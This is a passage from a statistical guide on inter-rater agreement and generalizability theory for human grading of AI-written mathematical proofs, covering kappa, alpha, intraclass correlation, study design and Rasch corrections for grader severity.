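quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure but allows any number of graders:

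alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha lets the user choose how to measure disagreement. For yes-or-no marks, disagreement is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it can be the squared difference. Alpha calculates chance disagreement from all the graders' scores pooled together, whereas kappa uses each grader's own rates. For the two sets of proofs above, alpha is 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

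The intraclass correlation estimates reliability, real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance), from the scores. It has several forms, which can give very different results. The absolute-agreement form counts differences in graders' severity as error, while the consistency form ignores them. Either form can describe the scores of one grader or the average of several, and the average is more reliable.

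| Scores to compare | Suitable statistic | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no mark, two graders | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa | Whether one answer is rare |
| Ordered score, two graders | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact agreement as well |
| More than two graders | Krippendorff's alpha | How it measures disagreement |
| Some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Why they are missing |
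| Totals and averages | Intraclass correlation | Which form it is |

Fleiss' kappa also works for more than two graders, but as James notes, it needs the same number of scores for every response.

Alpha can be calculated with scores missing, but it can't correct for the reason they are missing. If graders skip the hardest proofs, agreement on the rest will be too high. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which physicians graded answers, calculated agreement only for pairs in which neither physician had abstained. Projects that do this should also report how many pairs they left out. Agreement can be lower on pairs in which a grader was unsure. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), for which three people classified articles, agreement was 87.5% on all 120 pairs of judgments and 89.7% on the 107 in which both people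 were reasonably confident, so it must have been about 69% on the other 13.

### When one grader is harsher

Suppose grader A scores 100 responses on a scale from 0 to 4, giving each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 responses. Grader B scores every response one point lower. The two graders rank the responses identically but never give the same response the same score.

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
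| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared differences | 0.67 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Ordinary correlation | 1.00 |

Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that describing agreement between graders as a single concept is imprecise and can mislead, as this example shows. If both graders score every response and the project only ranks the responses, the consistency figure of 1.00 is the relevant one. If a response needs a 3 to pass, A passes 50% and B passes 25%, a serious problem that the consistency figure does not show. The statistics near 0.7 reflect the difference in severity, but two equally severe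 graders who often disagree in both directions could produce a similar value. Comparing the graders' mean scores distinguishes the two cases.

The choice of statistic also makes a large difference in real data. In the German study of students' reasoned answers, Baumartz and colleagues report both alpha and the intraclass correlation. When three people judged a yes-or-no criterion about treatment options in the Mount Everest task, alpha was 0.08, close to chance, while the intraclass correlation was 0.58. This correlation is the consistency form for the average of three graders, so it ignores differences in how strict the graders are, and averaging raises it from about 0.32 for one grader. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from graders saying yes at different rates.

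Graders can have different thresholds even when they mark only yes or no. In *BAIT* (2026), two people marked news articles for features that might trigger cognitive biases in readers. One marked "negativity bias" in 24 articles and the other in 11. A clearer definition could fix a difference in thresholds more easily than scattered mistakes, but readers need both graders' counts to tell which kind of disagreement it is.

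*BAIT* also measured whether the two people marked the same words. Their agreement on "hindsight bias" was highest for whether an article contained it, with a kappa of 0.63, but lowest for where it appeared, with an overlap score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Projects that ask graders to locate errors in a proof should therefore measure agreement on the location separately from agreement that an error exists.

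### Expert labels with very low reliability

Qualified, well-trained graders can still produce unreliable scores. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, analyzed ratings of mathematics lessons in about 300 American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. The 63 raters had been recruited for their mathematical background, had passed a certification exam, and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. They scored lessons from 1 to 3 on each of 13 rubric items.

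On the four items that Hardy examined most closely, only 9% to 15% of the variance in ratings, excluding differences in rater severity, reflected lasting differences between teachers. This range understates the raters' reliability, because each teacher's lessons also differ from one another. For the quality of the teacher's explanations, differences between teachers accounted for about 12% of the total variance, and differences between lessons by the same teacher accounted for another 21%. The other two-thirds came from the raters and from unexplained error.

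Hardy then compared the raters with language models trained on transcripts of the lessons. By the usual standard, the models were better than human experts, because on all 13 items their ratings correlated more closely with a human rater's than two human raters' ratings did with each other. For explanations, the correlation was 0.46 between a model and a human and 0.27 between two humans.

That standard is very low when the human ratings are unreliable. If two raters with independent errors correlate at 0.27, a perfect rater would correlate with each of them at √0.27, or about 0.52. A model can therefore easily exceed human agreement and still be far from perfect. On the explanations item, the models' ratings contained no detectable information about lasting differences between teachers. Hardy suggests that the models had picked up speech patterns that accompany high ratings but are not specific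 to good explanations. The transcripts did not mark whether a teacher or a student was speaking.

Unlike a lesson, a proof stays the same on every reading and a grader can check it line by line, so proof graders should be able to do better than Hardy's raters. But certifying graders and holding regular meetings does not guarantee reliable scores, and an AI grader may be inaccurate even if it agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

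### Why fixed labels are poor targets

Researchers often describe kappa values with labels from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual version of the scale, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Other authorities set different limits. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites a minimum of 0.60 for strong agreement, and adds that many texts recommend 0.80.

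No single kappa threshold can suit every project, because kappa depends on the responses as well as the graders. The graders who were right 95% of the time had "almost perfect" agreement when half the proofs were valid, but only "fair" agreement when 98% were valid. Changing the statistic can also change the label. *RupeeBias* (2026), which had people check translations, applies conventional labels to PABAK, which can be much higher than kappa for the same graders.

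A label such as "fair" or "substantial" also leaves out the uncertainty in kappa. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.92 in the mixed set of proofs and about 0.16 to 0.73 in the mostly valid set, which spans from below "fair" to "substantial". If grader A changed one verdict in the mostly valid set, so that both graders rejected six of the same proofs instead of five, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns that changing one label in 100 texts can shift alpha greatly when positive labels are rare.

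Checking whether the disagreement would change the project's conclusions is more useful than labeling the kappa. A modest kappa may be acceptable if the ranking of models and their success rates are about the same using only grader A's scores or only grader B's. But if a model passes 60% of the time with A and 45% with B, its success rate isn't trustworthy, however the kappa is labeled.

### Agreement before discussion, and accuracy

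Projects have to calculate agreement from the graders' original, independent scores. Once graders have discussed and settled their disagreements, their scores match because of the discussion, and the agreement no longer predicts how two people would grade the next response. *RupeeBias*, *BAIT* and *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* all measured agreement before any discussion. Discussion can still improve the final scores, so a project should store the scores from before and after it. Graders should also avoid discussing individual responses during grading, since they may carry a colleague's opinion over to similar responses.

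Even independent graders can agree on a wrong score, as the three who believed the false rule about primes did. In *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation*, Borowiec and Castle (2019) therefore measured agreement between graders separately from accuracy, which they defined as agreement with experts' scores. They had found low agreement between graders scoring schoolchildren's scientific arguments, so they asked five graders to think aloud while scoring and revised the parts of the rubric that had confused them. Four new graders then used both versions, and their agreement and accuracy were higher with the revised one.

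The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Baumartz and colleagues point out that an AI grader more accurate than the people it joins would lower the group's agreement. The same applies to a human expert who joins weaker graders and finds the errors they miss. Mixing in proofs with known flaws can show which grader is right.

### What to report

Graders' agreement on one criterion is weak evidence that they agree on another, so agreement should be reported for each criterion. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also recommends interpreting agreement separately for each dimension.

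| Score | What to report |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no criterion | The four counts (both yes, both no, only A yes, only B yes), percent agreement, and kappa or alpha |
| Criterion with ordered levels | Exact agreement, agreement within one point, quadratic weighted kappa or alpha, and each grader's mean |
| Total | Intraclass correlation with its form, each grader's mean, and agreement on whether the response passes |
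| Overall score | The same figures as for a criterion with ordered levels, and agreement on whether the response passes |

The four counts matter most for a rare error, because readers can calculate the other statistics from them. With more than two graders, a report should give the counts for each pair. In the Polish study, kappa was 0.74 for all judgments together, but 0.47 for one pair and 0.90 for another. Each pair shared only 40 articles, so the interval for the pair with the lower kappa was wide, from 0.16 to 0.73.

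The intraclass correlation for total scores should match how the project uses them. If one person will grade each response, the figure for a single grader applies, even if several people graded the sample. If the project averages three graders' scores, it can report the figure for that average. The absolute-agreement form is right for success rates.

It also helps to have graders score a few responses twice without telling them, as the drug-discovery study did with five repeated questions. Graders who often disagree with their own earlier scores will also disagree with other graders, and discussing standards won't remove that part of the disagreement.

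Every statistic needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws responses at random from the sample, with repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculates the statistic. *AVCORP* repeated this 2,000 times for some of its kappas and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. If a sample includes many responses to each problem, drawing whole problems, each with all its responses, is safer, because graders who misjudge one response to a problem may misjudge the others in the same way.

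The bootstrap fails when graders never disagree, because every resample also shows perfect agreement. In that case, the upper limit of the disagreement rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of responses. For the 200 traces that both people passed in *AVCORP*, that limit is 1.5%, provided the traces are independent.

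## How many graders and problems are needed

Agreement statistics describe how consistently graders score one set of responses. Researchers who rank models also need to know whether the ranking would hold with different problems and graders. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and fellow psychologists developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, provides a way to estimate how much each source of variation contributes to the scores and then predict how reliable other grading designs would be.

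### Seven sources of variation

The model is the thing being measured, as the student is in a school examination. The problems and the graders are facets, meaning conditions of the measurement that could have been different. In a crossed design, every grader scores every model's response to every problem, in this example from 0 to 3. The scores vary for seven reasons. The variances in the table are invented for illustration.

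| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.20 | Some models are better than others |
| Problem | 0.30 | Some problems are harder for every model |
| Grader | 0.05 | Some graders are more severe with every response |
| Model by problem | 0.40 | A model does unusually well or badly on certain problems |
| Model by grader | 0.01 | A grader favors or penalizes a certain model |
| Problem by grader | 0.06 | A grader is unusually severe on certain problems |
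| Remainder | 0.30 | Everything else, such as an error that one grader overlooks in one proof |

The project is meant to measure only the first variance. The model-by-problem variance is the largest, and it would arise if one model were strong in geometry and weak in number theory while another were the reverse. Better graders could not reduce it, because it comes from the models' work and not the grading.

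A generalizability (G) study estimates these variances from real scores, and a decision (D) study uses them to predict the reliability of a design.

### From variances to reliability

A model's final score is an average over problems and graders, so each kind of error shrinks with the number of things it is averaged over. With *P* problems and *G* graders, the error that can change the ranking of models is:

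ranking error = model by problem ÷ *P* + model by grader ÷ *G* + remainder ÷ (*P* × *G*)

The other three variances drop out, because a hard problem or a severe grader lowers every model's score by the same amount. They matter for absolute scores, such as the claim that a model averages 2.1 out of 3:

absolute error = ranking error + problem ÷ *P* + grader ÷ *G* + problem by grader ÷ (*P* × *G*)

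With the model variance as the real variance, the usual reliability formula gives the generalizability coefficient for ranking and the index of dependability, or phi, for absolute scores.

Suppose the project is limited to 40 readings per model. It could have one grader read responses to 40 problems, two graders each read the same 20, or four graders each read the same 10.

| | 40 problems, 1 grader | 20 problems, 2 graders | 10 problems, 4 graders |
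|---|---|---|---|
| Model by problem | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| Model by grader | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| Remainder | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Ranking error | 0.0275 | 0.0325 | 0.0500 |
| Problem | 0.0075 | 0.0150 | 0.0300 |
| Grader | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| Problem by grader | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Absolute error | 0.0865 | 0.0740 | 0.0940 |
| Reliability for ranking | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
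| Reliability for absolute scores | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

In the first column, for example, the reliability for ranking is 0.20 ÷ 0.2275 = 0.88, and for absolute scores it is 0.20 ÷ 0.2865 = 0.70. One grader with 40 problems is best for ranking. For absolute scores, two graders with 20 problems are slightly better, because a single grader's severity affects every score and adding problems does not reduce that effect. With one grader, the reliability for absolute scores cannot exceed 0.20 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.77, however many problems are used.

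When every grader reads every response, a short formula gives the best number of graders for a fixed number of readings per model:

for ranking: √(readings × model by grader ÷ model by problem)

for absolute scores: √(readings × (grader + model by grader) ÷ (problem + model by problem))

With 40 readings, these come to 1 and about 1.9. With 400, they come to about 3 and 6, so additional readings should be spread across more graders as well as more problems.

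Even with a reliability of 0.88, close models can be hard to separate. The error variance of the difference between two models is twice the ranking error, or 0.055 in the first design, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.46 points on the scale from 0 to 3. This project will probably not detect a true difference of 0.2 points between two strong models. Reliability also falls when the models are more alike. If the model variance were 0.05 instead of 0.20, the same design would have a ranking reliability of only 0.65.

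### What a single grader conceals

The figures for one grader come from variances the project already knew. A project that has only used one grader cannot estimate those variances, because that person's severity raises or lowers every score and cannot be distinguished from a difference in the quality of the responses.

The usual way to calculate a margin of error makes this worse by understating the error. An analyst takes the variance of one model's 40 scores and divides it by 40. In the example, that variance is the sum of the variances for problem, model by problem, problem by grader and the remainder, which is 1.06. The estimated error variance is therefore 1.06 ÷ 40 = 0.0265, and the 95% margin is about 0.32 points. The true error variance is 0.0865, and the true margin is about 0.58 points. The calculation misses 0.06 of the error variance, which comes from the grader's overall severity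 and the grader's attitude to that model, because both affect all 40 scores equally.

### Dividing the work among graders

Most projects cannot have every grader read every response, and how they divide the work matters as much as how many graders they hire. The table compares four ways to assign graders when each model answers 40 problems and one grader reads each response.

| Who reads what | Ranking | Absolute scores |
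|---|---|---|
| One grader reads everything | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Each model has its own grader | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Four graders each take 10 problems and read every model's responses to them | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Each problem has its own grader, who reads every model's response to it | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Giving each model its own grader is the worst choice for ranking, because severity no longer cancels and the grader and problem-by-grader variances count as ranking error. Total ranking error becomes 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.009 = 0.079, up from 0.0275 when one person reads everything. Absolute error does not change, since each model's score depends on one person's severity in both designs.

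Dividing the work by problem avoids this, because the same person grades every model's response to a given problem. It also averages the graders' severity over four people, or 40, while each response is still graded only once. IMProofBench comes close to the last row, because the mathematicians who wrote its questions usually grade the responses. But the calculation assumes that graders are interchangeable, and question authors may share habits that other mathematicians lack.

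When graders divide the work by problem, low scores from one grader may mean that the grader is severe or that the problems are hard, and single readings are not enough to tell which. Having several graders read the same sample of responses makes it possible to separate these explanations and to correct for each grader's severity.

### These problems or all problems like them

These figures apply only if the problems represent a larger set of similar ones, which makes problems a random facet in the theory's terms. If the project makes a claim only about the problems it used, they are a fixed facet. A model's unusual strength on particular problems then counts as part of what the project measures, not as error, and the difficulty of the problems no longer adds to the absolute error.

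| Design | Ranking, fixed problems | Absolute scores, fixed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 40 problems, 1 grader | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 20 problems, 2 graders | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 10 problems, 4 graders | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In the last row, for example, the variance of interest is 0.20 + 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.24. The absolute error is 0.024, so the reliability is 0.24 ÷ 0.264 = 0.91. Ten problems with four graders had the lowest reliability for ranking when the problems were random, and now have the highest. But the claim is much narrower, because it describes performance on only those ten problems, while someone who says that a model is good at research mathematics is talking about problems outside the set. First Proof's third batch had only ten problems, so even perfect referees could not have shown with much certainty how the systems would rank on ten others.

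The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the same distinction for AI benchmarks in NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication in February 2026, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it treats the choice of questions as a source of error even though the questions are fixed.

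NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, these methods often gave narrower margins of error than simpler ones, but they require more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from a language model's inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions about tables of data more consistently than questions about logical validity.

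This inconsistency affects human grading too, since a model that attempts a proof twice may succeed only once. If graders read one response per problem, the 0.40 for model by problem includes this chance variation between attempts. If half of the 0.40 comes from chance, grading two responses to each of 20 problems leaves an error of 0.20 ÷ 20 + 0.20 ÷ 40 = 0.015 from this source, compared with 0.01 for one response to each of 40 problems. New problems are therefore a better use of graders' time, as long as the project has more good ones.

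### How variance divides in real grading

Most published studies are of students. In a study of children's writing, Kim and colleagues (2017) found that tasks accounted for about 30% of the variance in scores and graders for very little. They concluded that one grader was enough for a reliability of 0.80 if children completed enough tasks, but 0.90 required several graders and several tasks.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared human and AI graders. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two replies to emails, and two trained people and seven AI models gave every text an overall score. With two tasks of each type and two graders, the reliability for ranking students was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI models. The comparison is weak evidence about current models because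 the ones tested, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

A second result is more useful for planning. Song and colleagues calculated the reliability of one grader's score for one text twice, first treating the task as fixed, as the usual correlation between two graders does, and then treating it as one of many possible tasks.

| Graders | Task type | Same task | Any task of that type |
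|---|---|---|---|
| People | Story | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| People | Email | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| AI models | Story | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| AI models | Email | 0.65 | 0.29 |

People scored the emails more consistently than the stories, but one email was a slightly worse guide than one story to how well a student would write the next. The student-by-task variance was 0.297 for emails and 0.093 for stories. A project that reports only the agreement between graders would include the 0.85 and leave out the 0.54. The gap is wider in the invented example, where the figures are 0.66 for the same problem and 0.22 for any problem.

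With human graders, reliability reached about 0.8 either with four tasks of each type and one grader or with two tasks of each type and two graders. Both designs require the same number of readings, but students write half as much in the second, which is a strong reason for a school to prefer it. Models can write thousands of responses at little cost, so the limit on a project that grades them is the time experts need to read responses and write problems the models have not seen.

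Adding graders did not always make the average score more reliable. For the emails, one person and two AI models gave a less reliable average than one person and one AI model, because the AI scores were less reliable and had two-thirds of the weight in a simple average instead of half.

The closest of these studies to mathematics, *Inter-Rater Reliability Analysis in Performance-Based Assessment* (Köroğlu, 2025), had different results. Two graders used a detailed analytic rubric to score 80 students on ten applied statistics tasks. Differences between students accounted for 50.2% of the variance in scores, differences in task difficulty for 25.6%, and differences in grader severity for 16.6%. The interaction between student and task accounted for only 2.8%, so students who did well on one task usually did well on the others. The reliability was 0.98 for ranking students but 0.81 for absolute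 scores.

| Design | Ranking | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 1 grader | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 15 tasks, 1 grader | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 8 tasks, 2 graders | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Adding a second grader raised the absolute figure by 0.10, while nearly doubling the number of tasks barely changed it. However, the severity estimate comes from the difference between only two graders, and another pair might have differed much more or less.

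*Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool* tested two rubrics for medical students' clinical reasoning, one for observing students with patients and one for use after the encounter. Real differences between students accounted for only 12% and 16% of the variance, while the interaction between student and grader accounted for 23% and 24%. Graders therefore differed in how they ranked the students as well as in how severely they graded. A reliability above 0.7 would have required six graders with the first rubric and seven with the second.

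Untrained graders can add even more error. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, online workers scored the creativity of people's ideas. Differences between workers accounted for 26.6% of the variance in scores when people thought of new uses for objects, and 56.9% when they imagined the consequences of unusual events.

A short literature search in late 2026 found no study that divides the variance of human grades on model reasoning in this way, although one may exist. Projects cannot safely use a split from education instead, because models may be more uneven across problems than students who took the same course, which would favor more problems. Some graders in IMProofBench and *The Open Proof Corpus* overlooked errors or did not know a cited theorem. These lapses would mostly add to the remainder, which falls with more problems or more graders.

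### Analytic rubrics

A rubric with several criteria adds another facet, and the designer has to decide whether to treat it as fixed. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (2025), show the effect of this choice using 419 Norwegian schoolchildren's texts, which two graders scored on eight criteria. The reliability for absolute scores was 0.89 if the criteria were treated as a sample of many possible ones and 0.95 if they were treated as the only ones of interest. The second figure is appropriate for a grading project that will always use the same rubric, but Huebner and colleagues warn against choosing it just because it is higher.

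Treating all the criteria as versions of one score hides the differences between them. The multivariate form of the theory instead estimates a separate set of variances for each criterion, and the covariances between criteria. A covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. With two criteria and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the variance of the total is:

*w*₁² × variance₁ + *w*₂² × variance₂ + 2 × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × covariance

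The designer applies this formula once to the real differences between models and once to the errors. Suppose logic and clarity each have a weight of 0.5, and the variance between models is 0.30 for logic and 0.20 for clarity, with a covariance of 0.12. The real variance of the total is then 0.185. If each criterion has an error variance of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the total has an error variance of 0.025 and a reliability of 0.88. If a halo effect gives the errors a covariance of 0.03, the error variance rises to 0.04 and the reliability falls to 0.82.

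In the Norwegian data, errors on different criteria correlated at only 0.02 to 0.32, which suggests a weak halo effect. With half weight for legibility and punctuation, the predicted reliability of the total was 0.92 for one grader and 0.96 for two. But the analysis used one text per child and had no facet for tasks, so these figures do not show how well a child would write on another topic.

The method can also show whether two criteria rank students the same way once error is removed. Organization and sentence construction ranked the Norwegian children almost identically, with a correlation of 1.00, while spelling correlated at only 0.57 to 0.65 with the other criteria. Eskin, in *Generalizability of Writing Scores and Language Program Placement Decisions* (2022), found correlations of 0.98 to 1.01 between content, organization and language in the writing of 208 adult learners of English.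 These figures are estimates, which can exceed 1 even though a true correlation cannot. When three criteria correlate this strongly, a project that only ranks models could replace them with one overall score.

Eskin's study also shows the common mistake of treating criteria as separate pieces of evidence when the same graders have scored all of them on the same texts. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the three criteria rank people, treats them this way and was 0.97. The dependability of the total was only 0.78. A third task would have raised it to 0.82, and a third reading to 0.81. Because different pairs of graders read different texts, Eskin could not estimate how severe any individual grader was.

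### Why significance tests may need many ratings per item

Some research on AI evaluation appears to contradict the advice to add problems. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024; published at EACL 2026) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item can be too few. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and researchers usually require this probability, the *p*-value, to be below 5%.

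Homan and colleagues fitted a simulator to real ratings, such as how toxic people found comments on social media. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another that was slightly worse. They then checked how many items and ratings a test needed to tell the two apart. When they scored the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean answer and the human mean, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting a few per item on more items.

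The reason is that the target was people's average opinion, which a few ratings estimate poorly. Suppose ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1, and four ratings come from the model and four from people. The two averages will typically differ by about 0.56 even if the model is perfect. A model whose true average is off by 0.1 raises this difference by less than 0.01, so the error is very hard to detect. With 100 ratings on each side, the typical difference for a perfect model falls to about 0.11, and the same error raises it by about 0.03.

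Homan and colleagues found the opposite when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Adding items then helped more than adding ratings per item, perhaps because extra ratings change the two distances slightly without changing which is smaller. The best split between items and ratings per item therefore depended on the measure, even with the same simulated ratings.

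Grading proofs differs from both cases because graders score each model's own responses rather than a shared set of items, and their average opinion does not define the right answer. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt their method to ratings of model output, but they do not test this adaptation in their experiments. The formula for ranking error is a better guide for comparing models' average scores on proofs. A second reading of each proof reduces the model-by-grader variance and the remainder, but not the model-by-problem variance.

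Even so, adding problems is not always best. If a project with 40 problems and one grader doubles its readings by going to 80 problems, the reliability is 0.91 for ranking and 0.73 for absolute scores. If it instead adds a second grader on the original 40, the reliability is still 0.91 for ranking but 0.79 for absolute scores. The second grader helps the ranking just as much because, at 40 problems, the variance for model by problem has shrunk to the same size as the variance for model by grader.

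Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as independent, as if each grader had read only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their data sets, the same 123 people each rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for a test of accuracy rose from 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating to 0.045 when it kept each person's ratings together. For comments that people rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for a significant result in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

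Calculating a margin of error from one grader's 40 scores as if they were independent is a mistake. A grader who is severe on one response tends to be severe on the next, so the 40 scores contain less information than 40 from different people. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, although on the batched comments the smallest set sufficient for accuracy had one rating per item.

### Running a pilot

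A project can estimate its own variances by having several graders score the same responses from several models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to AI judges, recommends a small pilot that covers the factors that will vary in real use. Additional scores from an AI judge take only computing time. A human pilot is more expensive, but its scores can count toward the final results if the rubric does not change.

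A pilot with five graders, four models and ten problems would take 200 readings. That is enough to roughly estimate the model-by-problem variance, which rests on 40 combinations. The variance between graders is much harder to estimate, because precision depends on the number of graders, not on how much each one reads. The table shows how far the true variance between graders could lie from the estimate, even if the pilot measured each grader's severity exactly and severities followed a normal distribution.

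| Graders in the pilot | 95% interval for the true variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 to about 1,000 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.4 to 8 times the estimate |
| 10 | 0.5 to 3 times the estimate |

Two graders are therefore almost useless for this purpose, and even five leave a wide range. Before choosing a design, the project should repeat the calculation with a larger grader variance. If the variance in the example were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the reliability for absolute scores would be 0.46 with one grader and 40 problems, 0.57 with two graders and 20 problems, and 0.60 with four graders and 10 problems. The reliability for ranking would not change, because the same graders would still grade every model. A project that only ranks models can therefore tolerate a poor estimate of grader variance, but one that reports success rates should include more graders than the pilot's best estimate suggests.

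## Severe graders, lenient graders and drift over time

Suppose two models write equally good proofs, and two graders share the reading. One gives half a point more than a typical grader would, and the other gives half a point less. The lenient grader reads 80% of model A's responses and 20% of model B's, and the severe grader reads the rest. Severity then changes the models' average scores by these amounts:

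model A: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3

model B: 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3

Model A leads by 0.6 points although its proofs are no better. This false lead equals the gap in severity between the graders (1 point) multiplied by the difference between the share of Model A's responses that the lenient grader read (0.8) and the share of the other model's (0.2). It disappears if that grader reads the same share of both models' responses. Grading more responses in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the lead.

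The graders' averages alone cannot show that one grader is more lenient, because that grader's higher scores could also come from receiving better proofs. The project has to estimate grader severity and proof quality together to separate the two explanations.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The simplest correction would add half a point to every score from the severe grader. It fails at the ends of the scale, because even a severe grader can't give a worthless proof less than 0 and will often give a flawless one full marks. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre described in 1989, avoids this by working with the odds of each score instead of with points. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

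log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that a certain grader gives a certain response the score *k* on one criterion, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score.

| Term | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the response | Higher scores from every grader |
| δ | Difficulty of the criterion | Lower scores on that criterion for every response |
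| ρ | Severity of the grader | Lower scores for everything that grader reads |
| τₖ | Threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k* | Makes *k* harder to reach from the score below |

All four terms are measured in logits, and a difference of one logit changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Software fits the Rasch model by searching for the values that best explain the graders' scores.

A yes-or-no criterion has only one threshold, which can be set to 0. The probability of a yes is then:

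1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ − ρ))

The table applies this to a criterion of difficulty 0, a lenient grader with severity −0.5 and a severe grader with severity 0.5.

| Quality of the response | Lenient grader passes it | Severe grader passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% |

The graders always differ in severity by one logit, but this difference changes far more verdicts on borderline responses than on excellent ones. Severity therefore affects results most when many responses are close to the pass mark.

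Differences in grader severity can affect success rates more than averages. On a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, the lenient grader gives a response of quality 1 an average of 2.5, and the severe grader gives it 1.9. But the lenient grader awards the full 3 points 57% of the time and the severe grader 26%, so a project that counts complete solutions would report very different results depending on the grader.

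Graders also differ in how much of the scale they use. Centrality is a tendency to prefer the middle scores, and a central grader's thresholds lie far apart. A grader of average severity with thresholds at −3, 0 and 3 gives a response a 3 9% of the time, while one with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 gives the same response a 3 41% of the time. A central grader looks severe on good proofs and lenient on bad ones, and a single figure for severity can't show this pattern. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore give each grader their own thresholds.

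### Overlap between graders

The Rasch model can separate severity from quality only if graders score some of the same responses. Suppose the lenient grader reads all of model A's proofs and passes 82%, while the severe grader reads all of model B's and passes 62%. These pass rates would result if both models had a quality of 1 and the graders had severities of −0.5 and 0.5. They would also result if both graders had a severity of 0 and the models had qualities of 1.5 and 0.5. Both explanations predict the same scores, so the scores can't be used to choose between them.

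Grading every response twice does not guarantee enough overlap. If graders 1 and 2 always work together, and graders 3 and 4 do too, every response has two scores but no response is graded by members of both pairs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five graders per response and stress that the groups must also overlap.

Even when all the graders are connected, the pattern of connections affects precision. Suppose five graders form a chain in which each neighboring pair shares 16 responses, and the difference between two graders' scores for the same response has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The estimated gap between neighbors has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √16 = 0.2 points. The estimated gap between the first and last graders is the sum of four such estimates, so its standard error is 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 points. If all five graders instead scored the same 16 responses, every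 gap would have a standard error of 0.2 points. Both designs need 64 extra readings. The common set gives more precise estimates for graders who are far apart in the chain, but its 16 responses have to represent the range of work that the graders will see.

### What the Rasch model assumes

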